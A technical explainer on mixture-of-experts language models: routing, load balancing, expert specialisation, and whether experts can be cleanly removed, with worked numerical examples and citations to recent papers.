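# Mixture-of-experts models: how routing works, and whether their experts are localised, removable components

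## Experts, routers and the meaning of a removable component

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router. The router is a small learned function that picks a few experts for each piece of input and leaves the rest idle. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this design the dominant choice for scaling up language models. It is attractive because developers can add parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, without a matching rise in the computation for each word.

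The name "expert" suggests that each one specialises in a subject. If one expert held chemistry and another held French, an engineer could delete the French expert to save memory, or the chemistry expert to stop a model from helping with poisons. Whether real experts can be removed this way is an empirical question, and "removable" covers several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

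### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a typical layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In "the catalyst speeds up the reaction because it", attention can carry information from "catalyst" to the position of "it", and the feed-forward network can then transform that information.

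The attention and feed-forward parts each compute an update and add it to the vector, so the vector leaving a layer equals the vector that entered plus both updates. This running sum is called the residual stream. It makes deletion experiments easy, since a researcher can leave out one update and the model will still produce text. It also makes them hard to interpret, because information can reach the final layer by many routes and leaving out one update changes the input to every later layer.

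Inside a feed-forward network, a matrix turns the incoming vector into a list of hidden values, one for each neuron. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by how active the neuron is, so the network's output is the sum of these contributions.

### What the experts replace

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single feed-forward network with several, called experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the standard description, in which the router scores all the experts for a token, only the *k* highest-scoring ones run, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Each expert has its own neurons and parameters. All tokens share the rest of the model, including the attention, embedding table and residual stream. Many designs also have a shared expert, which runs regardless of the router's scores.

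Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. In December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It has 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones, or 5 per cent of the total. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, each layer has 256 routed experts, of which eight run for any token, plus one shared expert. Eight out of 256 is about 3 per cent, but the active share of parameters is higher because the undivided parts run for every token.

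The experts available for deletion can make up most of the parameters a model stores but less than half of those that process a given token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an exact count for a smaller model, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, another way of carrying information along a text. It has 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 routed experts of about 10 million parameters and a shared expert twice that size. The routed experts make up about 92 per cent of the 31.75 billion stored parameters. Only six of them run per layer for each token, so they make up about 42 per cent of the 3.31 billion active parameters (excluding input embeddings).

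*Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the parameters, including those of idle experts, have to be held in memory even though few are in use at any moment. According to Mint, holding Ergo in memory at full precision takes 16 graphics processors. Much of the interest in deleting experts comes from this memory requirement.

An expert also ordinarily belongs to only one layer. Expert 7 of layer 3 and expert 7 of layer 4 have different parameters and are selected by different routers. The number 7 is just a position in a list, so an engineer could shuffle the numbering within a layer, reorder the router's scores to match, and get the same output. *Tying the Loop* departs from the ordinary design by proposing that layers share experts to save memory. Because each layer ordinarily has its own experts, "the chemistry expert" of a model is already a doubtful phrase. The 31.75-billion-parameter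 system has 2,944 routed experts, and every token passes through 138 of them.

### Where the word "expert" came from

The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks alongside a gating network that learned which network should handle each case. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built such a mixture into a larger language model, as a layer between LSTM layers (an older kind of network for text). The layer had up to thousands of experts, all of the same design.

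The term "expert" described the division of labour that designers hoped for. Jacobs and colleagues achieved it on a small scale, using recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Different experts came to concentrate on different pairs of easily confused vowels, though in every run only two or three of the four or eight experts played any real part in the result. In language models, the term was never based on a finding. Shazeer and colleagues did report that their experts became highly specialised, and illustrated this with sample contexts for three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model. One of the three responded to the word "a" in phrases like "plays a critical", which is a speciality but not a subject area.

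Shazeer's layer also dropped a training method that the 1991 result depended on, which was to score each expert on producing the whole answer alone. Jacobs and colleagues adopted that method because they had noticed that when a system blends its experts' outputs and is scored on the blend, each expert learns to correct whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up sharing each case. Shazeer's layer goes back to a weighted sum of expert outputs. Running only a few experts at a time limits the blending but doesn't end it, and the residual stream adds up the contributions of all the layers anyway. Experts can still be self-contained in this design, but it lacks the original training pressure for them to become so.

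### Superposition

Clean removal is also difficult because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a city name" or "this sentence is in French". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

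The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a small example, a network that has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. If the features are present most of the time, the network stores only the two most important ones, as arrows at right angles to each other. If each feature is rare, it can store all five as arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle.

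A reading of one feature then includes traces of the others. The arrows can be labelled A to E in order around the circle. When only A is present, at strength 1, its neighbours B and E each read about 0.31, and the two arrows on the far side read below zero. The network sets negative readings to zero and can remove the 0.31 by subtracting a small constant. But when A and C are both present at strength 1, each reads about 0.19 before any correction, while B, which is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition is useful only because rare features seldom occur together.

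Deleting one of the two numbers would damage several features at once, since neither number belongs to any one of them. (Superposition is not the only possible cause of mixed-up neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons do not prove it by themselves.)

Whole experts can be polysemantic too. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that text contains far more fine-grained kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The effect of removing an expert depends on whether those kinds are related. An expert that handled anatomy, diseases and medical procedures would be a medical expert in the ordinary sense, and deleting it might impair the model's grasp of some medicine and little else. If it handled anatomy, tax law and rhyme instead, deleting it would damage the model's performance in all three.

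### Five tests for a removable component

People want removable experts for different purposes. A firm that hopes to run a cheap model for chemistry alone needs experts that can handle chemistry without the others. If a safety team wants to remove the model's chemistry ability, the rest of the model must still work afterwards and the ability must not return. Five tests distinguish these needs. The table uses made-up figures to apply them to expert 19 in layer 12 of an invented model with 24 layers and 64 routed experts in each. The chemistry exam has four options per question, so guessing earns 25 per cent.

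| Test | What has to be true | The invented "chemistry expert" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective use | The model uses the component mainly for ability X | 69% of the tokens it processes come from chemistry texts | Pass |
| Necessity | Removing the component destroys X | With its output set to zero, the exam score falls from 80% to 30% | Pass |
| Specificity | Removing the component leaves other abilities intact | Accuracy on legal citations falls from 90% to 60% | Fail |
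| Sufficiency | X survives when the other specialised components are gone | Without the other 1,535 routed experts, the exam score is 25% | Fail |
| Durability | After removal, X does not return with rerouting or light retraining | The score climbs to 55% with rerouting and 74% after brief retraining | Fail |

Selective use is the easiest of these to measure, because it requires only a record of the router's choices. It is also easy to misread, because the router can strongly prefer an expert for one subject while sending it mostly tokens from other subjects. Suppose chemistry makes up 1 per cent of the text, and the router picks expert 19 for 45 per cent of chemistry tokens and 0.2 per cent of all others. Chemistry then accounts for 69 per cent of the tokens the expert processes, as shown in the table. If the router picked the expert for 3 per cent of other tokens instead, it would still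 pick it 15 times as often for chemistry tokens as for others, but only about 13 per cent of the expert's tokens would be chemistry.

Heavy use does not make an expert necessary either. Herbst and colleagues observe that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output may be close to zero. Even a large output might duplicate what another expert supplies, or concern something marginal, such as the subscripts in formulas. In either case, the exam score could have stayed near 80 per cent without that expert. Being necessary for chemistry also does not make a part of the model a chemistry component, since removing attention would ruin performance on chemistry and everything else.

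The loss of legal citations is what removing a polysemantic expert would produce, and it would be hard to predict from the routing record. If legal citations made up 0.1 per cent of all tokens and all of them went through expert 19, they would be only about 15 per cent of the tokens it processed, even though they depended on it completely. Specificity also means little without necessity. An expert that the router never selects passes the specificity test perfectly, because removing it harms nothing, including chemistry.

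If the citations had survived, the expert would have been both necessary and specific, but it could still have done only one step of the work. An expert in layer 3 might recognise formulas, expert 19 might work out which substances react, and one in layer 20 might turn the result into words. Removing any one of them would ruin the exam score, but none could produce that score alone. The sufficiency test is lenient, as it leaves attention, embeddings and any shared experts in place. A single expert would still be very unlikely to pass, because the other 23 layers would have no routed experts. It is fairer to test a group of experts spread over many layers, and all five tests apply to groups too. A larger group tends to pass the necessity and sufficiency tests more easily, but the specificity test less easily. A model might also contain two groups that duplicate each other, so that each is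 sufficient for chemistry but neither is necessary.

Whether removing an expert has a lasting effect depends on what happens afterwards. Researchers can ablate an expert (switch it off) by setting its output to zero, which leaves a term missing from the layer's sum, or by barring the router from choosing it, so that the next-highest-scoring expert runs instead. In the invented example, the model scores 30 per cent on the exam with the output zeroed and 55 per cent with the substitute, so part of the expert's apparent necessity came from the missing term. Brief retraining then raises the score to 74 per cent, near where it started.

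A model can learn chemistry afresh from enough chemistry text, so that recovery counts against the removal only if the damaged model needed much less training than a similar model that never learned the subject. If the second model needs a hundred times as much training to reach 74 per cent, then most of the chemistry was still in the damaged model, in parameters that the deletion had not touched. If both need about the same amount, deleting the expert removed the chemistry.

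## How the router chooses experts and how training shapes its choices

Zeroing the invented chemistry expert lowered the model's exam score by 50 points, while running another expert in its place lowered it by only 25. The difference comes from how a layer selects and blends its experts. Training determines which experts the router selects for which tokens. It rewards good predictions but also forces the router to spread tokens across experts, which can prevent the experts from specialising by subject.

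### One token through one layer

The router and the experts both read a rescaled copy of the residual stream at the token's position, a vector *x*. The router holds one learned vector *w*ᵢ for each expert *i*. The expert's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *x*

Some routers also add a constant to each score. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, call this single linear step the standard router in open-weight models. Such a simple function can compute little on its own, so if "catalyst" should go to different experts in a chemistry paper and in a business memo, attention and the earlier layers must already have encoded that difference in *x*.

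The usual next step is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

With top-k routing, the layer keeps the *k* experts with the largest values and usually rescales those values so that they sum to 1 again. The results are the weights *g*ᵢ. Each selected expert then runs on *x*, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to the existing stream *h*. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) gives the full sum for a layer that also has shared experts:

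new stream = *h* + Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *S*ⱼ(*x*)

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of a selected expert and *S*ⱼ(*x*) that of a shared one, which needs no weight because it always runs.

Suppose a layer has four experts, no shared expert and *k* = 2, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The router picks experts 1 and 2, which have the highest values, and rescales those values to sum to 1, giving weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose one number in the stream's vector is 5.0, and for that number expert 1 outputs 4 and expert 2 outputs 1. The layer adds 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1 = 3.19, so the number becomes 8.19. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, so the model never computes what they would have contributed.

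Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The four scores in the example become 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, and the rescaled weights of the two selected experts are 0.55 and 0.45. Both functions preserve the order of the scores, so the router selects the same two experts, but expert 2 now supplies 45 per cent of the blend instead of 27. In DeepSeek's next model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the router instead takes the square root of a softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to zero for very negative scores and close to the score itself for large ones.

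Some models skip the rescaling. The formulas in Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), *EMO*, and in Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, use the softmax values directly, so the two chosen experts would have weights of 0.61 and 0.22.

Real routers choose among far more combinations. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, selects 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. That allows 4,426,165,368 possible selections in each layer and about 10¹⁵⁴ across all 16. Gu and colleagues count only the top expert in each layer of a model with 24 layers of 16 experts. They still get about 10²⁹ paths, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large training run.

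A trained model never uses most of its possible paths, and it may not need many. Gu and colleagues took a model in which neighbouring layers share a router, listed its most frequent paths after 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, and then allowed only those paths for the rest of training. With 500 paths, average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 48.86 per cent, against 48.71 with unrestricted routing. With only 10 paths, it fell to 46.22. The main paths had evidently formed very early in training.

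### Two ways to remove the same expert

Suppose a researcher zeroes the output of expert 1 in the worked example. The router still selects experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but expert 1 now contributes nothing. The layer adds only 0.27 to the stream, so the result is 5.27 instead of 8.19.

If the researcher instead bars expert 1 from selection, for instance by setting its score to minus infinity, experts 2 and 3 run with rescaled weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If expert 3 outputs 6 for this token, the layer adds about 2.9, bringing the value in the stream to 7.9. This is close to the value with expert 1 included, even though expert 1 had the highest score.

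Barring an expert can change the stream more than setting its output to zero. If expert 3 had output −6, the stream would have left with a value of about 3.4, further from the original than with the output set to zero. The substitute may be useful, useless or harmful, and its score only roughly indicates which.

Zeroing produces an unusually small update, of a size that was rare in training, so some of the damage may come from that size and not from the loss of anything the expert had learned. Barring is closer to what happens when an engineer deletes an expert to save memory, but it also brings in expert 3 and raises the weight of expert 2 from 0.27 to 0.62. A drop in the exam score after barring could come from either of these changes or from the missing output.

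In models that don't rescale, it also matters whether the researcher bars an expert before or after the softmax. Barring expert 1 after the softmax leaves experts 2 and 3 with weights of 0.22 and 0.14. Barring it before the softmax gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.35, about two and a half times as large. Two teams could therefore both report removing expert 1 but have tested quite different layers.

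With every method, the routers in later layers read an altered stream and may pick different experts, so part of the damage may come from unmodified experts.

### Why routers collapse without load balancing

At the start of training the router's vectors are random, so some experts happen to receive more tokens than others. Training improves an expert only on the tokens it processes, so the busy experts get better, the router learns to score them higher, and they receive even more tokens. The idle experts stay near their random starting point, so the router continues to give them low scores. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a layer in which a few experts dominate and the parameters of the rest are redundant.

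Uneven use also wastes time. Developers usually place different experts on different processors, and the whole layer has to wait for the processor with the most tokens.

The usual remedy is an extra penalty in training, called the auxiliary loss or load-balancing loss:

*L* = *N* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

*N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is expert *i*'s share of token assignments, and *P*ᵢ is the average softmax value the router gave it. If the router uses four experts evenly, every *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the penalty is 1. If every token in the batch had the scores in the worked example, experts 1 and 2 would each receive half the assignments, and the penalty would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.22) = 1.66.

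Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, but a count such as *f*ᵢ has no smooth slope to follow, because an expert is either in the top *k* or outside it. The adjustment therefore acts through *P*ᵢ, lowering the router's values for experts in proportion to how overused they are. Developers multiply the penalty by a small constant, such as the 0.01 that Gu and colleagues use for their ordinary models, so that it influences the router without overriding the language task.

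The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens are about, so an expert that handles all the chemistry tokens gets the same penalty as an equally busy one that handles a random sample of all tokens. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) also proves, in a simplified model, that such a penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever all the tokens have in common.

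Some designs can avoid collapse without the penalty. When Gu and colleagues made each block of four neighbouring layers share one router, the experts stayed in balanced use without it. That version also reached a higher average accuracy (49.62 per cent) than a standard model with separate routers and the penalty (47.53 per cent). Removing the penalty from the standard model made its training erratic.

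### Balancing over a few texts or over many

The batch of text over which the system counts *f*ᵢ matters a great deal. Large training runs split each batch into smaller micro-batches and send them to different processors. Most training software computes the penalty on each micro-batch separately. According to Qiu and colleagues, a micro-batch often holds only a few texts, commonly from a single domain.

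Suppose one processor receives only computer code. To minimise the local penalty, the router has to spread that code evenly over all the experts. The same applies to a micro-batch of law or poetry. No expert can then become the main destination for code, even if that would be useful.

Qiu and colleagues removed this constraint by having the processors share their counts, so that the penalty applies to the whole batch. Code can then go mainly to some experts and law to others, as long as the load across the whole batch is even. In models with 3.4 billion total parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens, balancing over 512 texts instead of 4 lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 8.167 to 8.038. A model with 15 billion parameters improved from 48.1 to 54.3 per cent on a test of school mathematics.

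The routing changed too. When Qiu and colleagues balanced locally, no expert was selected for more than 15 per cent of the tokens in any domain they compared, and the experts were used almost equally on literature. When they balanced over the whole batch, many experts were each selected for more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens.

A bigger sample also gives a steadier estimate of how heavily each expert is used, which alone might have explained the improvement. To test this, Qiu and colleagues tried a third version, which drew tokens at random from the whole batch but only as many as a micro-batch holds. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as when they used every token in the batch. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the variety of the text rather than the size of the sample.

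Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, reached a similar result with a more direct measure of specialisation. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with mostly different scripts, using 32 experts, 4 of which ran per token. A perfect division would therefore give each language four experts. For each expert, they measured the share of its language-specific tokens that came from its most common language.

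Across 98 configurations, stronger balancing made expert use more even but mixed the languages. Counting expert use over more texts reduced this trade-off, and with a large enough count, four different balancing methods all did well. In models of 9.6 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, balancing over 64 texts gave clearly better predictions than balancing over 4, although the experts were used equally evenly in both cases. The largest gains came on specialised material such as scientific papers and mathematics.

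The language experiment makes specialisation unusually easy, because a Thai token looks nothing like a Hebrew one, whereas texts on chemistry and cookery share most of their words. Even with the eight languages, forcing every token to the experts assigned to its language gave worse predictions than any learned router that Falke and colleagues tried. They got their best results by forcing only the half of the tokens that were most typical of a language and letting the router assign the digits, punctuation and names that occur in all eight.

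### Balancing with biases

The auxiliary loss pulls the router away from the choices that are best for prediction. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method, which adjusts the selection of experts without changing the language loss. Each expert has a bias *b*ᵢ, and the router selects the experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is now the score after the sigmoid. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), an expert's bias goes down by a fixed step if it has received too many tokens and up by the same step if it has received too few.

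As *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses, the bias affects only which experts run. Their weights still come from the original scores. In the worked example, the sigmoid values were 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. If expert 2 is overloaded and expert 3 underused for 60 updates in a row, with a step of 0.001 (the size DeepSeek used for V4), their selection values become 0.67 and 0.68, so expert 3 runs in place of expert 2. Expert 3's weight still comes from 0.62, which gives experts 1 and 3 shares of 0.59 and 0.41.

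The bias makes routing records harder to interpret. Expert 3 processed the token even though the router scored expert 2 higher for it, because expert 2 was heavily used for other text. A researcher who recorded only the selections would count this as a preference for expert 3. The bias also affects removal, because the router replaces a barred expert with the one that has the next-highest biased value, which may not have the next-highest score.

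The bias method balances the load. In the original comparison between models that use a softmax, the busiest expert carried 94 per cent more than an even share with the auxiliary loss and 3 per cent more with biases, while perplexity was nearly the same (9.604 and 9.599). DeepSeek also claimed that V3 performs better than models balanced by auxiliary losses alone. Qiu and colleagues found no such advantage when both methods used counts from the same texts. Perplexity was 8.521 with biases and 8.167 with the loss when counting over 4 texts, and 8.080 and 8.038 when counting over 512. Falke and colleagues also found the two methods about equal when both counts covered the same amount of text. The advantage DeepSeek reported may therefore have come from counting over more text.

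Both DeepSeek models combine biases with a light penalty for uneven use of experts within a single text, with a weight of 0.0001 in V4. Similar pressure worked against specialisation in the experiments with small batches, though DeepSeek intends the penalty only to prevent extreme imbalance.

Biases can also fail outright. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that runs only one of the 96 experts in each layer for each token. In its lower layers, the load stayed uneven, so the biases kept growing until they outweighed the router's scores. The expert with the highest bias then received nearly all the tokens, whatever they contained.

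DeepSeek ran into another kind of instability while training V4. The loss would suddenly jump, and the jumps coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing seemed to make these values more extreme. DeepSeek found that it helped to select experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and use the current parameters for everything else. The developers did this only after a jump and later returned to normal training. They say they don't fully understand why it works.

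### Routes that training never tries

Load balancing decides how busy the experts are, but the language loss has to teach the router which expert suits which token. It can do this only for the experts that ran. Yoon and colleagues write out the effect of a small change in expert *j*'s score on the loss *C* for one token. For an expert in the selected set, it is

∂*C*/∂*s*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ × [∇*C* · (*E*ⱼ(*x*) − blend)]

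and for every other expert it is zero. The "blend" is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, and ∇*C* is the direction in which changing that sum would raise the loss fastest. Training therefore raises an expert's score when its own output would have been better than the blend and lowers it when it would have been worse.

In the worked example, the blend was 3.19. If a larger number would have improved the prediction, training raises the score of expert 1, which output 4, and lowers that of expert 2, which output 1. Expert 3 would have output 6, and running it alongside expert 1 would have given a better result, 4.36. But the model never computed that result, so training can't use it to adjust the router. In models that don't rescale, the scores of idle experts do get a small adjustment because they appear in the softmax, but the adjustment doesn't depend on what those experts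 would have output. Load balancing may send more tokens to expert 3 in future, but it doesn't take into account whether expert 3 would have improved the prediction for this token.

To find out how much this matters, Yoon and colleagues compared actual routes with alternatives in four trained models. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer. They had it solve hard mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions. For each token, they drew 32 other sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts in the last layer. They ran each set in place of the one the router chose and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution.

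For 79 per cent of tokens, the alternative routes gave the right continuation a probability close to 100 per cent, and the choice of experts hardly mattered. The best route beat the actual one by 0.2 percentage points. For another 7 per cent of tokens, the alternatives gave the right continuation an average probability of 50 per cent or less. The actual route gave it 40.2 per cent for these tokens, and the best alternative gave it 60.6 per cent. The actual route was the best of the 33 for only 0.8 per cent of them.

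The 20-point gap overstates what a better router could gain, because anyone who tries 33 routes and keeps the best one, knowing the answer, will find an improvement. The low rank is also weaker evidence against the router than it seems. Chance alone would put the actual route first 3 per cent of the time, but the alternatives were random variations on that route, and such variations tend to produce the extreme results, both good and bad. The actual route was among the best ten for 37 per cent of the hard tokens, slightly more than the 30 per cent expected by chance. It was therefore about average, which still means that the router was poor at identifying the best experts for the tokens where the choice mattered most.

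Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the router of the last layer, which is less than 0.001 per cent of the model, to prefer the better routes. Success on competition mathematics rose slightly for two models. The researchers present these gains only as evidence that experts the router had not been choosing already had some of the needed ability. They changed one layer at a time, so the combined effect of better routing in all layers is unknown.

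This matters for removal because a record of the experts a model uses for chemistry may omit others that could also handle it. Blocking the usual experts, or lightly retraining the router, could lead the model to use the others.

### Shared experts, small experts and other designs

The basic design has many variants. Developers chose most of them for speed or load balance, but each one changes how the experts can divide the work.

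A shared expert processes every token, so it can learn the skills that most text requires. In the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) explains that without a shared expert, several routed experts tend to learn the same general skills. If the shared expert handles grammar, for example, deleting a routed expert should harm grammar less, making the removal more specific. But the shared expert also processes text about chemistry, so some knowledge of chemistry may remain in it after every routed "chemistry expert" has been deleted. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has no shared expert and relies on balancing expert use over the whole batch.

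Many recent models have also moved to smaller experts. A layer that runs 2 of its 16 experts for each token has 120 possible selections. Cutting each expert into four and running 8 of the resulting 64 takes about the same computation but raises the number of possible selections to 4.4 billion, as in OLMoE. Smaller experts can in principle take on narrower jobs. But because each token now depends on eight of them, each expert contributes less to the result, and a researcher may have to remove a whole group to see an effect.

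Gu and colleagues separately tested the effect of changing the number of active experts. In a layer with 16 experts, running two gave the best average accuracy, about 50 per cent, while running one or all sixteen gave about 46 per cent. They suggest that when many experts contribute, each receives a weaker training signal and is less likely to specialise. The accuracy results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, because they don't measure specialisation.

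Some systems put a hard limit on how many tokens an expert may process. Suppose 1,000 tokens each go to one of ten experts, and the limit is 1.25 times an even load, or 125 tokens. If the router picks expert 3 for 180 tokens, expert 3 processes 125 of them. The other 55 skip the experts in this layer and continue in the residual stream unchanged, which is called token dropping. If experts specialised by subject, a text on one subject would load them unevenly, so more of its tokens would be dropped. Falke and colleagues found that stricter limits reduced the highest specialisation their models reached, and that the harm from dropping outweighed the benefits of specialising. DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens during training.

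Hardware can shape routing in other ways. As Li describes, DeepSeek-V2 limited each token to experts on a few devices to reduce traffic between devices. Two experts in such a model might often run together because they sit on the same device rather than because their work is related. DeepSeek-V4 dropped its predecessor's limit on how many machines a token's experts may occupy.

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection by assigning each expert a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for it. This keeps the load even, but a token may go to several experts or none. Whether an expert processes a chemistry token also depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the set of tokens it handles is less stable. Li notes that the method fits poorly with text generation, where a model produces one token at a time and can't compare it with later ones. This is one reason top-k routing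 has remained standard in language models.

In hash routing, a fixed, untrained rule assigns each vocabulary item to certain experts. DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first three layers. In those layers, the word "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or loans, because the assignment depends only on the token. Blocking one of these experts also requires deciding what should replace it, since the rule provides no next choice.

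Learned routers do improve performance, at least in the middle layers of a model. Gu and colleagues trained one version with random routers that they never updated. These still sent similar tokens to similar experts, but perplexity was 16.14, compared with 12.91 for learned routers. Average accuracy fell only from 47.5 to 45.1 per cent, so the experts had evidently adapted to an arbitrary division of the text and become fairly useful within it.

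### How recent models are configured

The designs differ widely in how many experts they have and how many of them run.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token (*k*) | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per expert if use is even | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
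| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.3% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| EMO (2026) | 127 | 8 | 1 | 14 billion | 1 billion | 6.3% | Wang, Bhagia and Min |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 0 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 6.3% | Li |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 6.3% | Yoon and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 32 | 4 | 0 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 12.5% | Yoon and colleagues |

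Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO differently from the others, restricting each document's tokens to a shared, limited pool of experts.

If tokens are spread evenly, each expert handles a share equal to *k* divided by the number of routed experts. This share limits how selective an expert can be. Suppose a subject makes up 1 per cent of the training text, as chemistry did in the invented example. In GPT-OSS-20B, an evenly used expert processes 12.5 per cent of all tokens, so even if it processed every chemistry token, chemistry would be only 8 per cent of its work. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chemistry could be up to 64 per cent. Real loads are not perfectly even, so an individual expert can exceed these figures, but balancing discourages this. An expert devoted to a rare subject is therefore much more feasible in a layer with hundreds of experts and few active ones than in a layer with 32.

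## Theory and small-scale experiments on why experts specialise

In a layer with hundreds of experts, one expert could handle only chemistry, or every expert could just as easily handle a random mix of topics. The experts all have the same design, start from random parameters and train on the same objective. Theory and small experiments can show why they should become different from each other, and whether the differences should follow subjects.

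### A proof that experts divide up clustered data

*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that training can divide data among identical experts. The proof uses artificial inputs that fall into clusters. Each input consists of several short vectors, called patches. One patch identifies the input's cluster. Another contains that cluster's "answer vector", whose sign gives the correct answer, +1 or −1. A third, the distractor, contains another cluster's answer vector with a random sign. The rest are noise.

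Suppose an input contains cluster A's answer vector with a plus sign and cluster B's with a minus sign. The correct answer is +1 if the input belongs to A and −1 if it belongs to B. A network that processes each patch separately and adds up the results can get both cases right only if the patch that identifies A adds more to the total than the patch that identifies B. If the two signs are reversed, the patch that identifies A must add less. The network can't meet both requirements, so it gets at least one of these four inputs wrong. The two signs conflict in half of all inputs, so if distractors are as strong as real answers, the error rate is at least one in eight, however many neurons the network has.

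A mixture of experts can avoid this limit, because the router can use the cluster patch to choose an expert that responds only to that cluster's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that training almost always finds this solution. At first, the router assigns inputs nearly at random. Each expert starts slightly closer to one cluster's answer vector than to the others, and training widens this difference until the expert is accurate on that cluster and poor on the rest. The router then learns to send each cluster to the experts that are accurate on it. An expert's speciality therefore depends on its random starting parameters. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) contains a proof with similar stages, except that the experts restart from new parameters once the router has learned the clusters.

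Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment, with four clusters and eight experts. In one run, four experts each received all the inputs from a different cluster, about 4,000 per expert, and the other four received none. The mixture averaged 99.5 per cent accuracy over ten runs, compared with 79.5 per cent for a single network with as many neurons.

They then tried linear experts, whose output is only a weighted sum of their input. These could in principle have solved the task perfectly, but after training, each expert received a fairly even mix of all four clusters. Accuracy was still 93 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a single linear network. A mixture can therefore perform much better than a single network without dividing the data by cluster, so good performance alone is weak evidence of specialisation.

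An expert can fail the necessity test even when the experts divide the clusters cleanly among themselves. The theorem assumes more experts than clusters and guarantees that every expert is good at some cluster, so at least one cluster has more than one capable expert. If a researcher disabled one of them, another might do the same work.

### How a router and its experts come to match

The proof explains how experts diverge in an artificial task. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, describe a mechanism that applies to ordinary language models. The router holds a vector *w*ᵢ for expert *i*, and each neuron *m* inside that expert has an input vector *u*ᵢₘ, which determines how strongly it responds to a token's vector *x*. When expert *i* processes the token, the effects of small changes in these vectors on the loss *C* are

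∂*C*/∂*w*ᵢ = *a* *x*  and  ∂*C*/∂*u*ᵢₘ = *b*ₘ *x*

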